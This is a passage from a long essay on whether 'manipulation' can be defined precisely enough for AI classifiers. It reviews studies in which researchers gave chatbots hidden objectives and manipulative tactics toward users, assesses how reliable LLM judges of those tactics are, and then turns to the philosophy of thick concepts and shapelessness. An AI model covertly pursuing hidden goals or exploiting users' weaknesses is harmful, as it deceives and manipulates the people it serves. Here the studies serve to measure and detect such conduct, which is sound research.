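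Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has captured a more stable representation of the cues, because the experts sided with it more often than with the laypeople. But an alpha of 0.15 is not far above chance, so the figures are better evidence that the hard cases divided everyone than that the judge handled them well.

When cues are uncommon, even a judge that is accurate on clear cases can produce many false alarms. Suppose a judge catches 94% of the replies that contain a cue and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which is roughly what the published figures for clear cases imply if they describe a single pool of replies. If 5 replies in 100 contain a cue, the judge will flag about 4.7 of them and about 4.75 of the other 95, so about half its flags will be false alarms. Akbulut and colleagues' judge flagged 30.3% of replies when the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative cues and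 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. False alarms at this rate couldn't explain the difference between the two conditions, but the true figure for the hidden-goal condition could be well below 8.8%.

*CogManip* covers more strategies and more models. In 1,000 scenarios, its researchers gave 13 language models a hidden objective and a description of a user's weaknesses, then had each model exchange four turns with another model that played the user. GPT-4o scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of the 15 strategies. The researchers told it to award points even for one extra empathetic sentence if the assistant had planned it as a tactic, and not to give a score of 0 lightly. High totals are therefore partly a result of the low threshold for awarding points.

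To check these scores, the researchers trained 14 annotators with at least a bachelor's degree and divided them into seven pairs. Both members of each pair independently scored the same 240 conversations, for a total of 1,680 conversations across the pairs. Most of the judge's totals fell between 20 and 40 out of 150, while some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120. Scoring habits differed even within pairs. After the researchers rescaled everyone's scores to have the same average and spread, the correlation between the judge and the humans was 0.459.

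*CogManip* calls this strong evidence that the judge is consistent with human annotators. The correlation is too large to be an accident in a sample of this size. But squaring it gives 0.21, so the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores. That may be enough to compare two models' average scores over hundreds of conversations, but it's a poor basis for deciding whether one conversation was manipulative.

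The weakest results come from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a chat window that would warn users about manipulative tactics as they appeared. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. An LLM classifier's agreement with them ranged from 0.010 to 0.106, hardly better than chance, so the team dropped the classifier.

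They avoided the problem in a way that most auditors could not. Their chatbot had to decide which tactic to use, if any, before it wrote each reply. The window then showed this choice to the user, so no classifier had to infer it from the text. In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version, nobody rejected a label outright. This is weaker support than independent labelling would have been, because the interviewees saw the labels before they gave their opinion.

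These studies use different tactics, models and instructions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But all three that compare models with people give reason for caution about models' individual verdicts, and the only very high accuracy was on replies the researchers selected because they were clear.

### Tactics used and effects on people

A classifier that identified tactics perfectly might still reveal little about whether they worked. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy experiments, the model's replies contained cues more than three times as often when the researchers told it to use them. Yet among participants who began neutral or leaning towards the model's side, a similar proportion strengthened their view in that condition (371 of 660, or 56%) as when the model had only a hidden goal (377 of 684, or 55%). Among those who read information cards, 312 of 666 (47%) did.

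Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or made participants doubt their surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for multiple comparisons. The model might also have appealed to guilt or fear when a participant was already resisting.

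Shen and colleagues tested how tactics relate to effects in everyday requests for advice. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness, investing and whether to trust companies with their data. The chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, a benign one or none, and in some conditions it also had a profile of the user. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One such statement, for a question about investing, was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

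The researchers then used GPT-4o to score the conversations with several existing detection methods, and compared the scores with how far each participant's rating had moved. A detector based on *MentalManip* had a correlation of −0.022 with the size of the change, and one designed for courtroom manipulation had a correlation of 0.039. Neither differed significantly from zero. The highest correlation, 0.137, came from a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, which is not a measure of manipulation.

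The detectors may still have detected manipulation. A user might see through an obvious trick, or change her mind because of good advice from a chatbot with a benign incentive. The researchers compared the detectors with the size of the change, whatever its direction or cause, so even a perfect detector of manipulation could have had a correlation near zero. Shen and colleagues make a similar point when they call the detectors linguistic classifiers rather than predictors of behaviour.

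Models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change itself. Given the conversation and the participant's first rating, four language models made predictions that correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Their typical errors were still large, at 20 to 22 points. Guessing the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22 points, because that was roughly the standard deviation of the changes.

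*CogManip* reports a much stronger relationship between tactics and effects. Models with higher manipulation scores met less resistance from the user, with a correlation of about −0.89. But this is weak evidence about how the tactics affect people. GPT-4o played the user, with instructions that gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering when the assistant exploited a weakness, and the same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance. The correlation also comes from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averaging removes much of the variation between conversations.

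Smith and colleagues provide better evidence that identifying tactics can help. In their main experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw labels and explanations of its tactics and incentives moved 78% less towards that objective than those who didn't. Accurate labels could therefore help users even if the number of tactics in a conversation poorly predicts how much people change their minds. However, the labels in this experiment came from the chatbot's own plan, and a company whose chatbot was manipulating people might not disclose that plan.

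### Error, vagueness and different values

Low agreement between labellers could have at least three causes. One is *error*, as when a tired labeller skims a long conversation and misapplies the concept. Another is *vagueness*, which leaves some cases without a settled answer, however carefully people read them. A third is *different values*. Two people who agree about the facts may be sure of opposite verdicts because one thinks it acceptable to frighten someone into a sensible decision and the other doesn't.

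Kappa can't distinguish these causes. The two labellers with a kappa of 0.52 disagreed about 20 messages. Perhaps they rushed, perhaps those 20 messages were borderline, or perhaps one objected to appeals to guilt and the other to flattery. The table of counts would look the same in each case. Researchers would need to collect more information, and each cause should leave a different trace:

| Cause | If the same person labels the message again a month later | If labellers get more time and better training | Where the disagreements occur |
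|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The verdict often changes | They agree more | In easy cases as well as hard ones |
| Vagueness | The verdict often changes | They still disagree | Mostly in borderline cases |
| Different values | The verdict usually stays the same | They still disagree | Wherever a disputed tactic appears |

These tests aren't perfect. Someone who has misunderstood the instructions will make the same mistake every time, which looks like a difference in values until training corrects the error. A difference in values can also appear mostly in borderline cases, if everyone agrees about the worst ones. Still, asking people to label the same messages twice would help distinguish differences in values from vagueness, and giving them more time would help distinguish vagueness from error.

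The published results help only a little in distinguishing between random slips, vagueness and different values. Accuracy drops sharply from Akbulut and colleagues' clear cases to their hard ones, which suggests that random slips are not the main problem, since slips should affect clear cases too. The drop fits vagueness well, and the researchers say that the cues are partly open to interpretation. But it fits different values almost as well. Different people labelled the two sets, which also makes them harder to compare.

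The rescaling in *CogManip* removes some of the evidence that researchers would need. Suppose one annotator gives three conversations totals of 5, 10 and 15, and her partner gives them 50, 60 and 70. After rescaling, their scores are identical. If her partner just tends to use higher numbers for the same judgments, the rescaling removes no useful information. But if her partner thinks all three conversations were seriously manipulative and she thinks they were nearly harmless, the rescaling hides a disagreement about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

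Smith and colleagues' chatbot recorded the tactic it had chosen, so researchers could check whether a labeller who saw an appeal to authority, for example, had identified the tactic correctly. But the record wouldn't show whether using that tactic was manipulative in the circumstances, so it couldn't resolve a disagreement about values.

Each cause of disagreement calls for a different response. A developer can reduce the effect of random errors by paying for more labels and taking a majority vote. For vague cases, it is better to let the classifier output a middling probability or to send the conversation to a person. More labels will not resolve a difference in values. If six of ten labellers are certain that a message is manipulative and four are certain that it isn't, a classifier trained on their votes may output 0.6, as it might if all ten were unsure. The developer has to decide whose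 standard the system should follow, and training a system against the classifier will reward it for exploiting whatever that choice gets wrong.

Jongepier and Klenk raise a similar problem for philosophers who test definitions against "our" intuitions, which may be mainly those of educated people in rich Western countries. Surveying a wider range of people would help, but Jongepier and Klenk point out that laypeople's answers may be unreliable if manipulation is a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp. A developer must likewise decide whose labels to trust on Akbulut and colleagues' hard cases, where experts and laypeople disagreed. The developer should prefer the experts' labels if the laypeople misread the definitions. But the experts' training is a much weaker reason to overrule laypeople who understood the replies and thought that some appeals to fear were fair.

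## Whether "manipulation" is evaluative by its meaning, and whether that matters

Suppose a chatbot warns Victor that his old boiler might leak carbon monoxide, to get him to buy a service plan. The risk is real and the chatbot doesn't exaggerate it, but it describes the danger vividly and frightens him. Two labellers agree on all of this. One marks the conversation as manipulative because she thinks nobody should frighten a customer into buying something. The other marks it as not manipulative because he thinks Victor needed a fright. If "manipulative" partly means "bad", they disagree about whether the word applies. If it doesn't, at least one of them has let a moral opinion settle a question about what kind of influence the chatbot used.

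The argument for shapelessness is about evaluative concepts, so it seems to count against a definition of manipulation only if manipulation is an evaluative concept. Philosophers disagree about whether it is.

### Does calling someone manipulative condemn her?

Jongepier and Klenk set out the main arguments. Some support the view that "manipulation" is evaluative by its meaning. Felicia Ackerman pointed out that several typical features of manipulation, such as deceiving people or using them for one's own benefit, are wrong on the face of it. Anyone who understands the concept apparently also understands that manipulation is bad, just as anyone who understands kindness knows that it is good. People also use the word to accuse each other. If Tonya tells Irving that he manipulated her, he will probably deny it or make an excuse.

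Neither point is decisive. "You woke the baby" is also an accusation, although none of its words means "bad". If deceiving people is wrong, manipulating them by deception is wrong whether or not badness is part of the meaning of "manipulation".

On the other side, people often use the word without criticising anyone, as when they say that psychologists manipulate research subjects in experiments an ethics board has approved. That use might express a different concept from the one in "Irving manipulated Tonya", so the philosopher Allen Wood offers a case from ordinary dealings between people. We might well admire a politician who silences a heckler at a rally by skilful manipulation instead of calling security guards to remove him.

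Wood's example suggests that manipulation isn't always wrong overall. Marcia Baron's work suggests that it could still be *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that something counts against it that other considerations might outweigh. "Manipulative" could therefore mean "bad in a certain way" even if people are sometimes justified in manipulating each other. Conversely, a kind of act can always be wrong without being wrong by definition. Poisoning a town's water supply may never be justified, but we can define it without mentioning wrongness.

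To test whether the politician did anything even slightly bad, we can ask whether it would have been better to silence the heckler just as quickly with an honest answer. If so, manipulating him was somewhat bad, and we admire her only because calling the guards would have been worse. Jongepier and Klenk think artists are a harder case. A composer may write a passage to make the audience cry, and since people came to be moved, it is hard to find anything bad about it. But critics who call a film score manipulative are nearly always complaining. The composer example may show only that people can enjoy strong emotional influence, and that they stop calling it manipulative when they do.

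Wood also argues that if someone asks what is wrong with social media, "they can be manipulative" is a sensible and informative answer. But if badness were part of the meaning of "manipulative", the answer would partly repeat what the questioner had already assumed.

This argument is weaker than it looks. "It was cruel" is a good answer to "What was wrong with his joke?" because it rules out that the joke was stolen or just wasn't funny. Similarly, "manipulative" points to how social media influence people rather than how they store data. The answer won't persuade someone who doubts that anything is wrong, but a purely descriptive answer wouldn't either, until he had a reason to think that kind of influence was wrong.

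Some writers leave evaluation out of the concept, as Whitfield (2022) does explicitly in *On the concept of political manipulation*. His examples include callers who falsely tell minority voters that polling places have closed, and a voter who misstates her order of preference on a ranked ballot to get a better result. He expects readers to disagree about which examples are legitimate, but argues that they are all of one kind. Political opponents using this concept could agree that something was manipulation before arguing about whether it was justified. That is a good reason to adopt the concept, but it isn't evidence that ordinary speakers already have it, and many would hesitate to say that the voter had manipulated anyone.

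### Two accounts of how a thick term evaluates

Even if "manipulative" is evaluative, philosophers may be able to analyse it. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, whose analyses the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, combine a thin evaluation with an incomplete description. On their account, a distribution of goods is just if it is good and has certain properties that make any distribution good. The meaning of "just" restricts the word to distributions but doesn't specify what the properties are. An analysis of manipulation on the same pattern might be:

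*x* is manipulative if and only if *x* is bad and has some property *P*, to do with how it influences someone's thinking, that makes any influence with *P* bad.

The two people who labelled Victor's conversation could both accept this. They mean the same thing by "manipulation" but disagree about whether frightening a customer into a purchase makes influence bad.

In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Väyrynen doubts that people need to share an evaluation to talk about the same thing. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus despises justice, yet he seems to be arguing about the same subject as the people who praise it. Similarly, a sales trainer who sees nothing bad in working on customers' emotions can apparently argue with his critics about which pitches are manipulative, even though he doesn't think being manipulative makes a pitch any worse.

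In Elstein and Hurka's second pattern, the description also contains an evaluation. A courageous act, for instance, involves risking harm for goods that outweigh it, so we have to know which goals are good before we can tell whether an act is of the right type. Elstein and Hurka call this an *embedded* evaluation, as opposed to the *global* evaluation of the whole act as good. The word "mistake" in Noggle's definition of manipulation may be an embedded evaluation.

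Neither pattern gives a program a test for "bad", but the first makes the remaining task clearer. If influence can be bad in only six ways, and all six can be described in neutral terms, a developer can replace the word "bad" with a list of them. That would be a descriptive definition of a thick concept.

Väyrynen defends a *pragmatic view*, on which speakers convey a global evaluation by using thick words, but the evaluation isn't part of the words' meaning. When someone calls an act cruel, her main point is that the act is of a certain kind, and she takes for granted that such acts tend to be bad. Listeners pick this up because people seldom use "cruel" neutrally.

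*Thickness and Evaluation* (Eklund 2014), a review of Väyrynen's book, explains Väyrynen's two main arguments. The first is that speakers can set the evaluation aside. It seems acceptable to say that, whether or not a show is lewd, it isn't bad in any way related to sexual display. The second is that people who reject prudish values avoid the word "lewd" even in questions and denials. If "lewd" meant "bad because sexually explicit", they should be happy to say that the show isn't lewd. Their reluctance suggests that using the word conveys the evaluation even when nobody is calling anything lewd.

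Gus's case seems to fit. He could say, "Whether or not that pitch was manipulative, there was nothing wrong with it," and we would understand him. If a colleague asked him whether the pitch was manipulative, he might object to the question instead of answering no. But this kind of reluctance has other explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by Brent Kyle, who thinks the evaluation is part of the meaning. On his account, someone who asks whether a thing is lewd implies that it might be, and people who think nothing is lewd don't want to imply that.

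Even if Väyrynen is right, his view helps a developer less than it might seem, because it is only about global evaluations. According to the encyclopedia, it allows the meanings of thick words to contain embedded evaluations. "Manipulative" might not mean "bad" but still mean something like "working through a mistake", and the developer would then need a standard for mistakes.

### Can speakers take the evaluation back?

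Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested these intuitions on English speakers. Each participant read statements in which a speaker called Sally said something and then denied part of what people would normally take her to mean. For one group, Sally described Amy's behaviour with a word such as "rude" but added that she wasn't saying anything negative about it. Participants rated whether Sally contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). The analysis covered the 779 of 868 recruits who passed a short training round.

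They used six negative words ("cowardly", "cruel", "manipulative", "rude", "selfish" and "vicious") and six positive ones, such as "generous" and "honest". Other groups rated two kinds of statement for comparison. In some, Sally denied something that followed strictly from her words, as when she called an object a couch but said she didn't mean that it was furniture. In others, she denied something she had only suggested, as when she said that Zoe ate some of the cookies but added that she didn't mean Zoe had left any.

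| What Sally denied | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Something that followed from her words | 7.33 |
| A negative evaluation of behaviour | 7.29 |
| A negative evaluation of character | 7.21 |
| A positive evaluation of character | 6.22 |
| A positive evaluation of behaviour | 5.98 |
| Something people usually suggest with such words | 3.04 |
| Something she suggested only in that context | 2.70 |

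For negative words, taking back the evaluation seemed about as contradictory as denying that a couch is furniture. Every negative word, including "manipulative", also got a higher contradiction rating than its positive counterpart. These results support the view that badness is part of what "manipulative" means. But the figures in the table are averages over six words, so they don't show that "manipulative" works exactly like "cruel".

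The experiment also doesn't rule out some pragmatic views. Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge that speakers might convey an evaluation that isn't part of what makes their statement true but that they still can't easily take back. They count Väyrynen among those who predict that speakers can easily take it back. But his own examples mostly begin with "whether or not", while Sally's statements were blunt denials. A fairer test of his view would have people rate both kinds of sentence.

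Willemsen and Cepollaro, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discuss a further experiment, which Willemsen ran with Judith Martens. Sally called something Jim had done cruel, but added that she wasn't saying he should have acted differently. For every thick word tested, the average contradiction rating was below the midpoint of the scale, and lower than the ratings for denying a mere suggestion. People seem to find it contradictory to call an act cruel without criticising it, but not to call it cruel while leaving open whether it was the right thing to do. If they treat "manipulative" in the same way, Wood's politician is not evidence that the word isn't evaluative, because people could admire what the politician did overall and still count the manipulation against it.

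In her part of the symposium, Bianca Cepollaro warns that both sides can explain the results of the first experiment. Those who think the evaluation is part of the word's meaning can say that participants sometimes read Sally's words non-literally, which made her seem less contradictory. Those who think speakers only convey the evaluation can say that the association is so routine that people find it hard to ignore. On balance, the results favour a negative evaluation in the meaning of "manipulative", but not strongly enough to base a definition on that.

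### Pain, redness and the forms of organisms

Väyrynen has a more general objection, which applies whether or not "manipulation" is evaluative by its meaning. The case for shapelessness relies on outrunning, the outsider's failure to identify new cruel acts from descriptions of past ones. Väyrynen replies that the outsider would have the same trouble with any word whose extension nobody can state in other terms, and that many such words aren't evaluative.

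His examples include "red", "horse" and "painful". A burn, a toothache and a stiff neck are all painful, but someone who didn't understand the word would struggle to extend the list using descriptions that don't mention pain. His most developed example is biological morphology, the study of the forms of organisms. Removing a gene may not affect an organism's development, because of redundancy among its genes, while removing a particular group of cells may disrupt it badly. A structure can therefore keep its role while its underlying processes change, and structures that biologists classify as the same may have nothing in common that they could describe without morphological terms.

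Some philosophers accept that outrunning isn't unique to evaluative concepts but think it occurs only in concepts that reflect human interests, as "funny" and "tasty" reflect our interests in humour and food. Väyrynen answers that neither "painful" nor the concepts of morphology seem to depend on a specifically human interest. So if cruelty outruns every description that leaves out the word "cruel", this shows at most that we can't reduce cruelty to something else, not that its being evaluative is the reason.

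McDowell might welcome the comparison. He thinks that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire in learning the rule, and that nobody can fully capture mathematical practice from outside it. Väyrynen replies that this position is very controversial. Anyone who draws large conclusions from the shapelessness of value would have to accept parallel ones about arithmetic and biology.

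Väyrynen's "painful" may be a poor example of a neutral word, because some people would say that pain is bad by its nature. "Red" is a better example, but it should encourage a developer. Many different mixtures of light look the same shade of red, and a program with a good model of the human eye could pick them out. The objection needs only one good example, and morphology is the safest, because nobody thinks that biologists are praising or criticising a bone when they classify it.

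The objection also brings out an ambiguity in what developers are looking for. If "manipulative" is a purely descriptive word, then manipulative acts trivially share a descriptive feature, being manipulative. This is no use to a program, because a formal definition has to use *other* descriptive terms, which someone could apply without already understanding "manipulative".

### Four places where manipulation might belong

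Whether a concept is evaluative by its meaning and whether it has a definition of this kind are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | Definable in other descriptive terms | Not definable in such terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluative by meaning** | "Selfish", once the context fixes a threshold | "Cruel", if its defenders are right about shapelessness |
| **Not evaluative by meaning** | "Widow" | "Limb", if Väyrynen is right about morphology |

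"Selfish" belongs in the first cell only if badness is part of its meaning, which Väyrynen doubts. But he gives a plausible account of how a descriptive test for it could work. Roughly, someone is selfish if she chooses a benefit for herself over a larger benefit for others, and the difference exceeds a threshold θ:

others' benefit − own benefit > θ

Suppose Ravi takes the last concert ticket, which is worth 5 to him and would have been worth 9 to his sister. The difference is 4, so he was selfish if the threshold is 3 but not if it is 6. Once the context fixes the threshold, a program able to measure the benefits could apply the test without any concept of selfishness.

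Manipulation could be in any of the four cells. If it means influence that is bad in one of a few describable ways, the term is evaluative and definable. If no list of those ways could be complete, the term is evaluative but has no descriptive definition. Manipulation could also be a neutral term for influence that makes people's reasoning worse by some measurable standard, and we would decide separately when that is bad. Or it could be like sarcasm, which isn't bad by definition but is hard to put into rules.

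Whether "manipulative" is neutral or evaluative therefore does not settle whether it has a formal definition. Developers can test definitions on cases without first resolving the argument about the word's meaning.

### Who settles a hard case, and what happens when values change

The argument still matters for deciding who should make the final judgment. If badness is part of the meaning of "manipulative", psychologists can find out how frightened Victor was and whether he would have bought the plan calmly, but their training gives them no special authority on whether it was fair to frighten him. The company would have to defend its choice of judges much as it would for any other moral decision. It should also expect lasting disagreement. Davis (2022) notes in *Thick concepts and reasons for action* that some philosophers think it typical of evaluative concepts that competent people can reasonably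 disagree about whether they apply.

If "manipulation" is a neutral word, experts on influence have a stronger claim to decide what counts as manipulation, but they may still be unable to settle every case. Väyrynen cites an old puzzle about whether a rule against vehicles in a park applies to a jeep that is part of a war memorial. "Vehicle" isn't an evaluative word, but its meaning doesn't settle the question, so someone has to decide. "Manipulative" also comes in degrees, as "generous" does. What counts as generous depends on whether we are discussing millionaires or paupers, and we might similarly tolerate more emotional pressure from a parent at bedtime than from a mortgage adviser. Väyrynen thinks it is an open question whether setting such thresholds must involve values.

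Eklund also raises the possibility that even if a word's meaning is neutral, people may need a particular evaluative outlook to recognise what it refers to. People without that outlook can still use the word, just as someone who overhears a conversation about Bob can refer to Bob without being able to pick him out. An auditor who didn't understand why anyone minds being manipulated might use "manipulative" correctly in her reports, but she would depend on other people to identify the cases.

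The meaning of the word also affects what a developer must do when values change. Suppose a charity encloses a free pen with its letters because people who receive a gift feel obliged to give something back. Most donors see no harm in this today, but in twenty years they may think it wrong to create a sense of debt. If "manipulative" means "bad because of how it influences someone's thinking", they will start calling the letters manipulative, and a definition that excluded the letters will need revising. This is so whether the letters were manipulative all along, as those who believe in objective moral facts will say, or the word came to apply to them when the community's values changed, as those who think badness depends on such values will say.

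If "manipulative" is neutral, the definition can stay the same, because the letters still influence people in the same way. The donors have changed their minds only about whether that kind of influence is acceptable. A developer who had kept the definition of manipulation separate from the policy on when to allow it would need to revise only the policy.

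## Whether successful learning proves that a pattern exists

A child who has learned the word "cruel" from a few examples can apply it to acts unlike any she has seen, which is hard to explain if cruel acts have nothing in common. If her success proves that cruel acts share a descriptive pattern, then a classifier that learned to recognise manipulation from examples might prove that manipulative acts share one too, even if nobody could say what it was.

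### From a few cases to new ones

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) made a similar argument against *particularists*, philosophers who deny that any set of principles captures morality. They begin with an example in which we learn that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she had to break it to save a life, then change back when we learn that many more people died as a result. Kirchin uses reversals like these to suggest that descriptions can't fully capture kindness, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith use them to show how much descriptive information guides our moral judgments.

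Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends shapelessness against them and sets out their argument in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People have limited time and limited minds, so they learn a concept from a limited number of cases.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, perhaps something enormously complex, which the learners have picked up.
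4. This is as true of evaluative concepts as of any others, so the acts they cover share a descriptive pattern.

The pattern can be made up of several features, none of which every case has. Suppose there were only four games. The first two share feature F₁, the second and third share F₂, and the third and fourth share F₃. No feature is common to all four, but every game has F₁ or F₂ or F₃, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as something the games have in common. Tsu points out that what they have in common must be more than being on a list of games, since everyone agrees that every game is on that list. Saying that every game has at least one feature from a list is a more serious claim, because someone could invent a fifth game that had none of them.

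The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if learners must pick up some similarity, that similarity need not be descriptive.

### What the learner picks up

A particularist can say that cruel acts are alike in being cruel, and that the child has learned to recognise this evaluative similarity. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, accepts that people gain a general competence from particular cases. According to *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, he thinks a principle can serve as a "reminder" of how a feature can matter. A child who has seen teasing hurt someone knows to watch for teasing, without believing that all of it is cruel.

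Tsu gives an example from Chinese culture, in which an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his even older parents. A Chinese onlooker may see this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch the dance several times and notice everything the performances had in common, yet have no idea why anyone called them pious. He needs to learn how the local people see things, and further descriptions of the dancing won't teach him that.

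Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that words apply to things because of how the things are. A child recognizes cruelty from things she can see and hear, such as tears and a tone of voice, not through a special sense. If the acts people call cruel had no pattern at this level, it would be incredible that people applied the word so consistently to them and to nothing else. We also expect people to justify different verdicts by a difference in the facts. Someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural has to explain why he doesn't oppose spectacles.

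Tsu replies that people consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. But this example does little to help the particularist. "Jadeite or nephrite" may be too trivial to interest a philosopher looking for principles, but a jeweller can use it to decide which stones are jade. A similar list of what counts as manipulation would be very useful to a developer.

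A better reply is that the regularity may lie in the learners. A dripping tap, a neighbour's laugh and the sound of someone chewing may have little in common except that they annoy people. A child could still learn the word "annoying" from a few examples, because her ears and nerves are like everyone else's, so the next annoying sound will annoy her too. Similarly, children might extend "cruel" to new cases because they come to share other people's reactions.

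This reply defeats the claim that there *must* be a descriptive pattern in the acts. It doesn't show that there isn't one, and McDowell never claimed that it did. A developer could also still try to model people's reactions, which a program might be able to do even if it couldn't find a pattern in the acts themselves.

Successful learning does rule out arbitrary verdicts. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) describes a salad bar with 30 ingredients, some of which are delicious alone but disgusting together, so you could only be sure of finding the best salad by considering all 1,073,741,823 combinations. If each combination's taste were unrelated to the others', you could try 5,000 of them and learn nothing about the next. Similarly, if conversations differed in 30 yes-or-no facts and someone tossed a coin to decide which were "manipulative", a learner who had seen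 5,000 verdicts would be right about half the time on the rest. If she were right 95% of the time, she would have picked up some regularity, either in the conversations or in the people who judged them.

### Prototypes and early neural networks

The philosopher Jay Garfield objected that people could learn a common feature only if it was fairly short and clear, in which case someone should have stated it by now. Nobody has convincingly stated one even for "game". Neural networks weaken this objection because they can learn very complicated rules from examples that nobody, including their designers, can put into words.

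By the 1990s the philosopher Paul Churchland was using such networks as a model of moral knowledge. A network turns each case into a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Training changes the network until cases with the same verdict lie close together. The middle of such a group is a *prototype*, and the network classifies a new case by its nearest prototype. On Churchland's view, someone who has learned about cruelty has acquired a prototype of a cruel act, not a definition.

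The idea fits some psychological evidence. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. Tsu, following Dancy, takes Rosch's work to suggest that people learn the features of typical examples rather than a feature that all the examples share.

This helps the particularist less than it might seem to. If a network measures distance in descriptive terms, being closer to the prototype of a manipulative conversation than to that of an honest one is itself a descriptive pattern. Prototypes also seem to explain how quickly people reach a verdict better than they explain what makes it correct, since a penguin is a less typical bird than a robin but just as much a bird.

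Dancy suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify situations without relying on principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) tested this suggestion and raised doubts about it using simple recurrent networks, which take in a description piece by piece while keeping a running record of what came before. Guarini was interested in "surveyable" standards, which are limited in length and complexity. Some are *contributory*, meaning they specify how one feature counts without settling the verdict (for example, "deception counts against an act"). Guarini thinks such standards are attempts to state how cases resemble each other.

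Dancy would reply that a feature need not always count in the same direction, a view philosophers call *holism* about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humor may be a reason to make it at a party, a reason not to make it at a funeral, and no reason at all in some other setting.

But a formula can represent a feature that changes direction. In the flattery cases, let *w* be 1 if Nora approaches Sam at a weak moment and 0 if she doesn't. Let *r* be 1 if Sam asked her to choose such a moment and 0 if he didn't. The choice of moment could then contribute

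*w*(1 − 2*r*)

to a score for manipulation. This is +1 if she chose a weak moment uninvited and −1 if he had asked her to. The same fact counts for manipulation in one case and against it in the other, although the formula never changes. A neural network can learn many such interactions at once. Holism therefore doesn't show that manipulation lacks a pattern, unless the interactions go on forever.

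Results from the early networks couldn't settle whether a pattern exists. Someone has to choose which facts to include in a small network's case descriptions, and particularists worry mainly about the facts that nobody thought to include.

### What a perfect classifier would show

Imagine a classifier that receives a full description of a conversation, including what each person knew and intended, and always correctly identifies whether anyone was manipulated. It might seem to refute shapelessness, since it sorts the cases by arithmetic alone, without making any value judgments.

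Stenseke argues that perfect moral machines are impossible because many ethical problems require more computation or learning than any machine could manage. A perfect classifier might be impossible for similar reasons. Imagining one is still useful, because if even a perfect classifier wouldn't refute shapelessness, an accurate but imperfect one wouldn't either.

There are four different things that the classifier might show:

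- *A computable function exists*: some procedure takes each description to the correct verdict.
- *A short definition exists*: a person could read the procedure and apply it.
- *The cases have an intelligible similarity*: someone could understand what unites them without already having the concept of manipulation.
- *The verdicts are correct for all possible cases*, and not just for the ones that somebody has tested.

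The existence of a computable function that identifies manipulation doesn't show that the manipulative cases are similar in any way. If no description of a case can be longer than 10,000 words, the number of possible descriptions is vast but finite. Someone with unlimited time and paper could write the correct verdict beside each one, and a program could then classify every case correctly by looking it up in this table. But the program could use the table just as easily if its author had chosen every verdict by tossing a coin.

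According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers on both sides generally agree that the enormous lists guaranteed by supervenience don't count as moral principles, because they are full of irrelevant facts and explain nothing. Even those who use supervenience to argue for principles concede that the argument needs further premises.

A real classifier is not a lookup table, and is often too small to contain one. A model with 10 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, holds 160 billion bits. Forty yes-or-no facts have about 1.1 trillion combinations, so the model couldn't store a separate one-bit verdict for each. If it were right about all of them, it would have to exploit some regularity. This is better evidence of a pattern than the fact that a function exists, but it doesn't supply a short definition, and no auditor could read 10 billion weights and use them to judge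 a conversation.

Successful learning also doesn't show that the regularity is intelligible without the concept. Väyrynen formulates shapelessness as the thesis that no "independently intelligible" descriptive similarity unites the cases. A perfect simulation of the brain of a woman who is an excellent judge of manipulation, like a learned classifier, would do nothing but arithmetic. It would give the right verdicts because it reproduced her reactions, including her disapproval. McDowell could accept all this and still say that nobody will understand why she groups those cases together without understanding what she objects to.

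The same may be true of the perfect classifier. The description "conversations to which this network gives a probability above 0.5" contains no evaluative words, but it doesn't help anyone understand what those conversations have in common.

Some discoveries would still count as evidence against shapelessness on this interpretation. For example, researchers might study the network and find that it was checking for the kinds of mistake in Noggle's definition, such as an emotion that doesn't fit the facts. If that test matched every verdict, and they could explain "fit" without evaluation, they would have found an intelligible descriptive pattern.

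The complaint does help developers see that shapelessness, as Väyrynen understands it, rules out a definition that people can read and apply without the concept, but not a classifier that works.

### Why a language model is not McDowell's outsider

McDowell's argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, depends on the premise that an outsider couldn't learn to apply an evaluative word to new cases. Philosophers have supported this premise mainly by asking readers whether it seems plausible. A language model that recognised manipulation might look like the first real outsider to prove it false, because it has no experience of growing up or of being tricked out of money.

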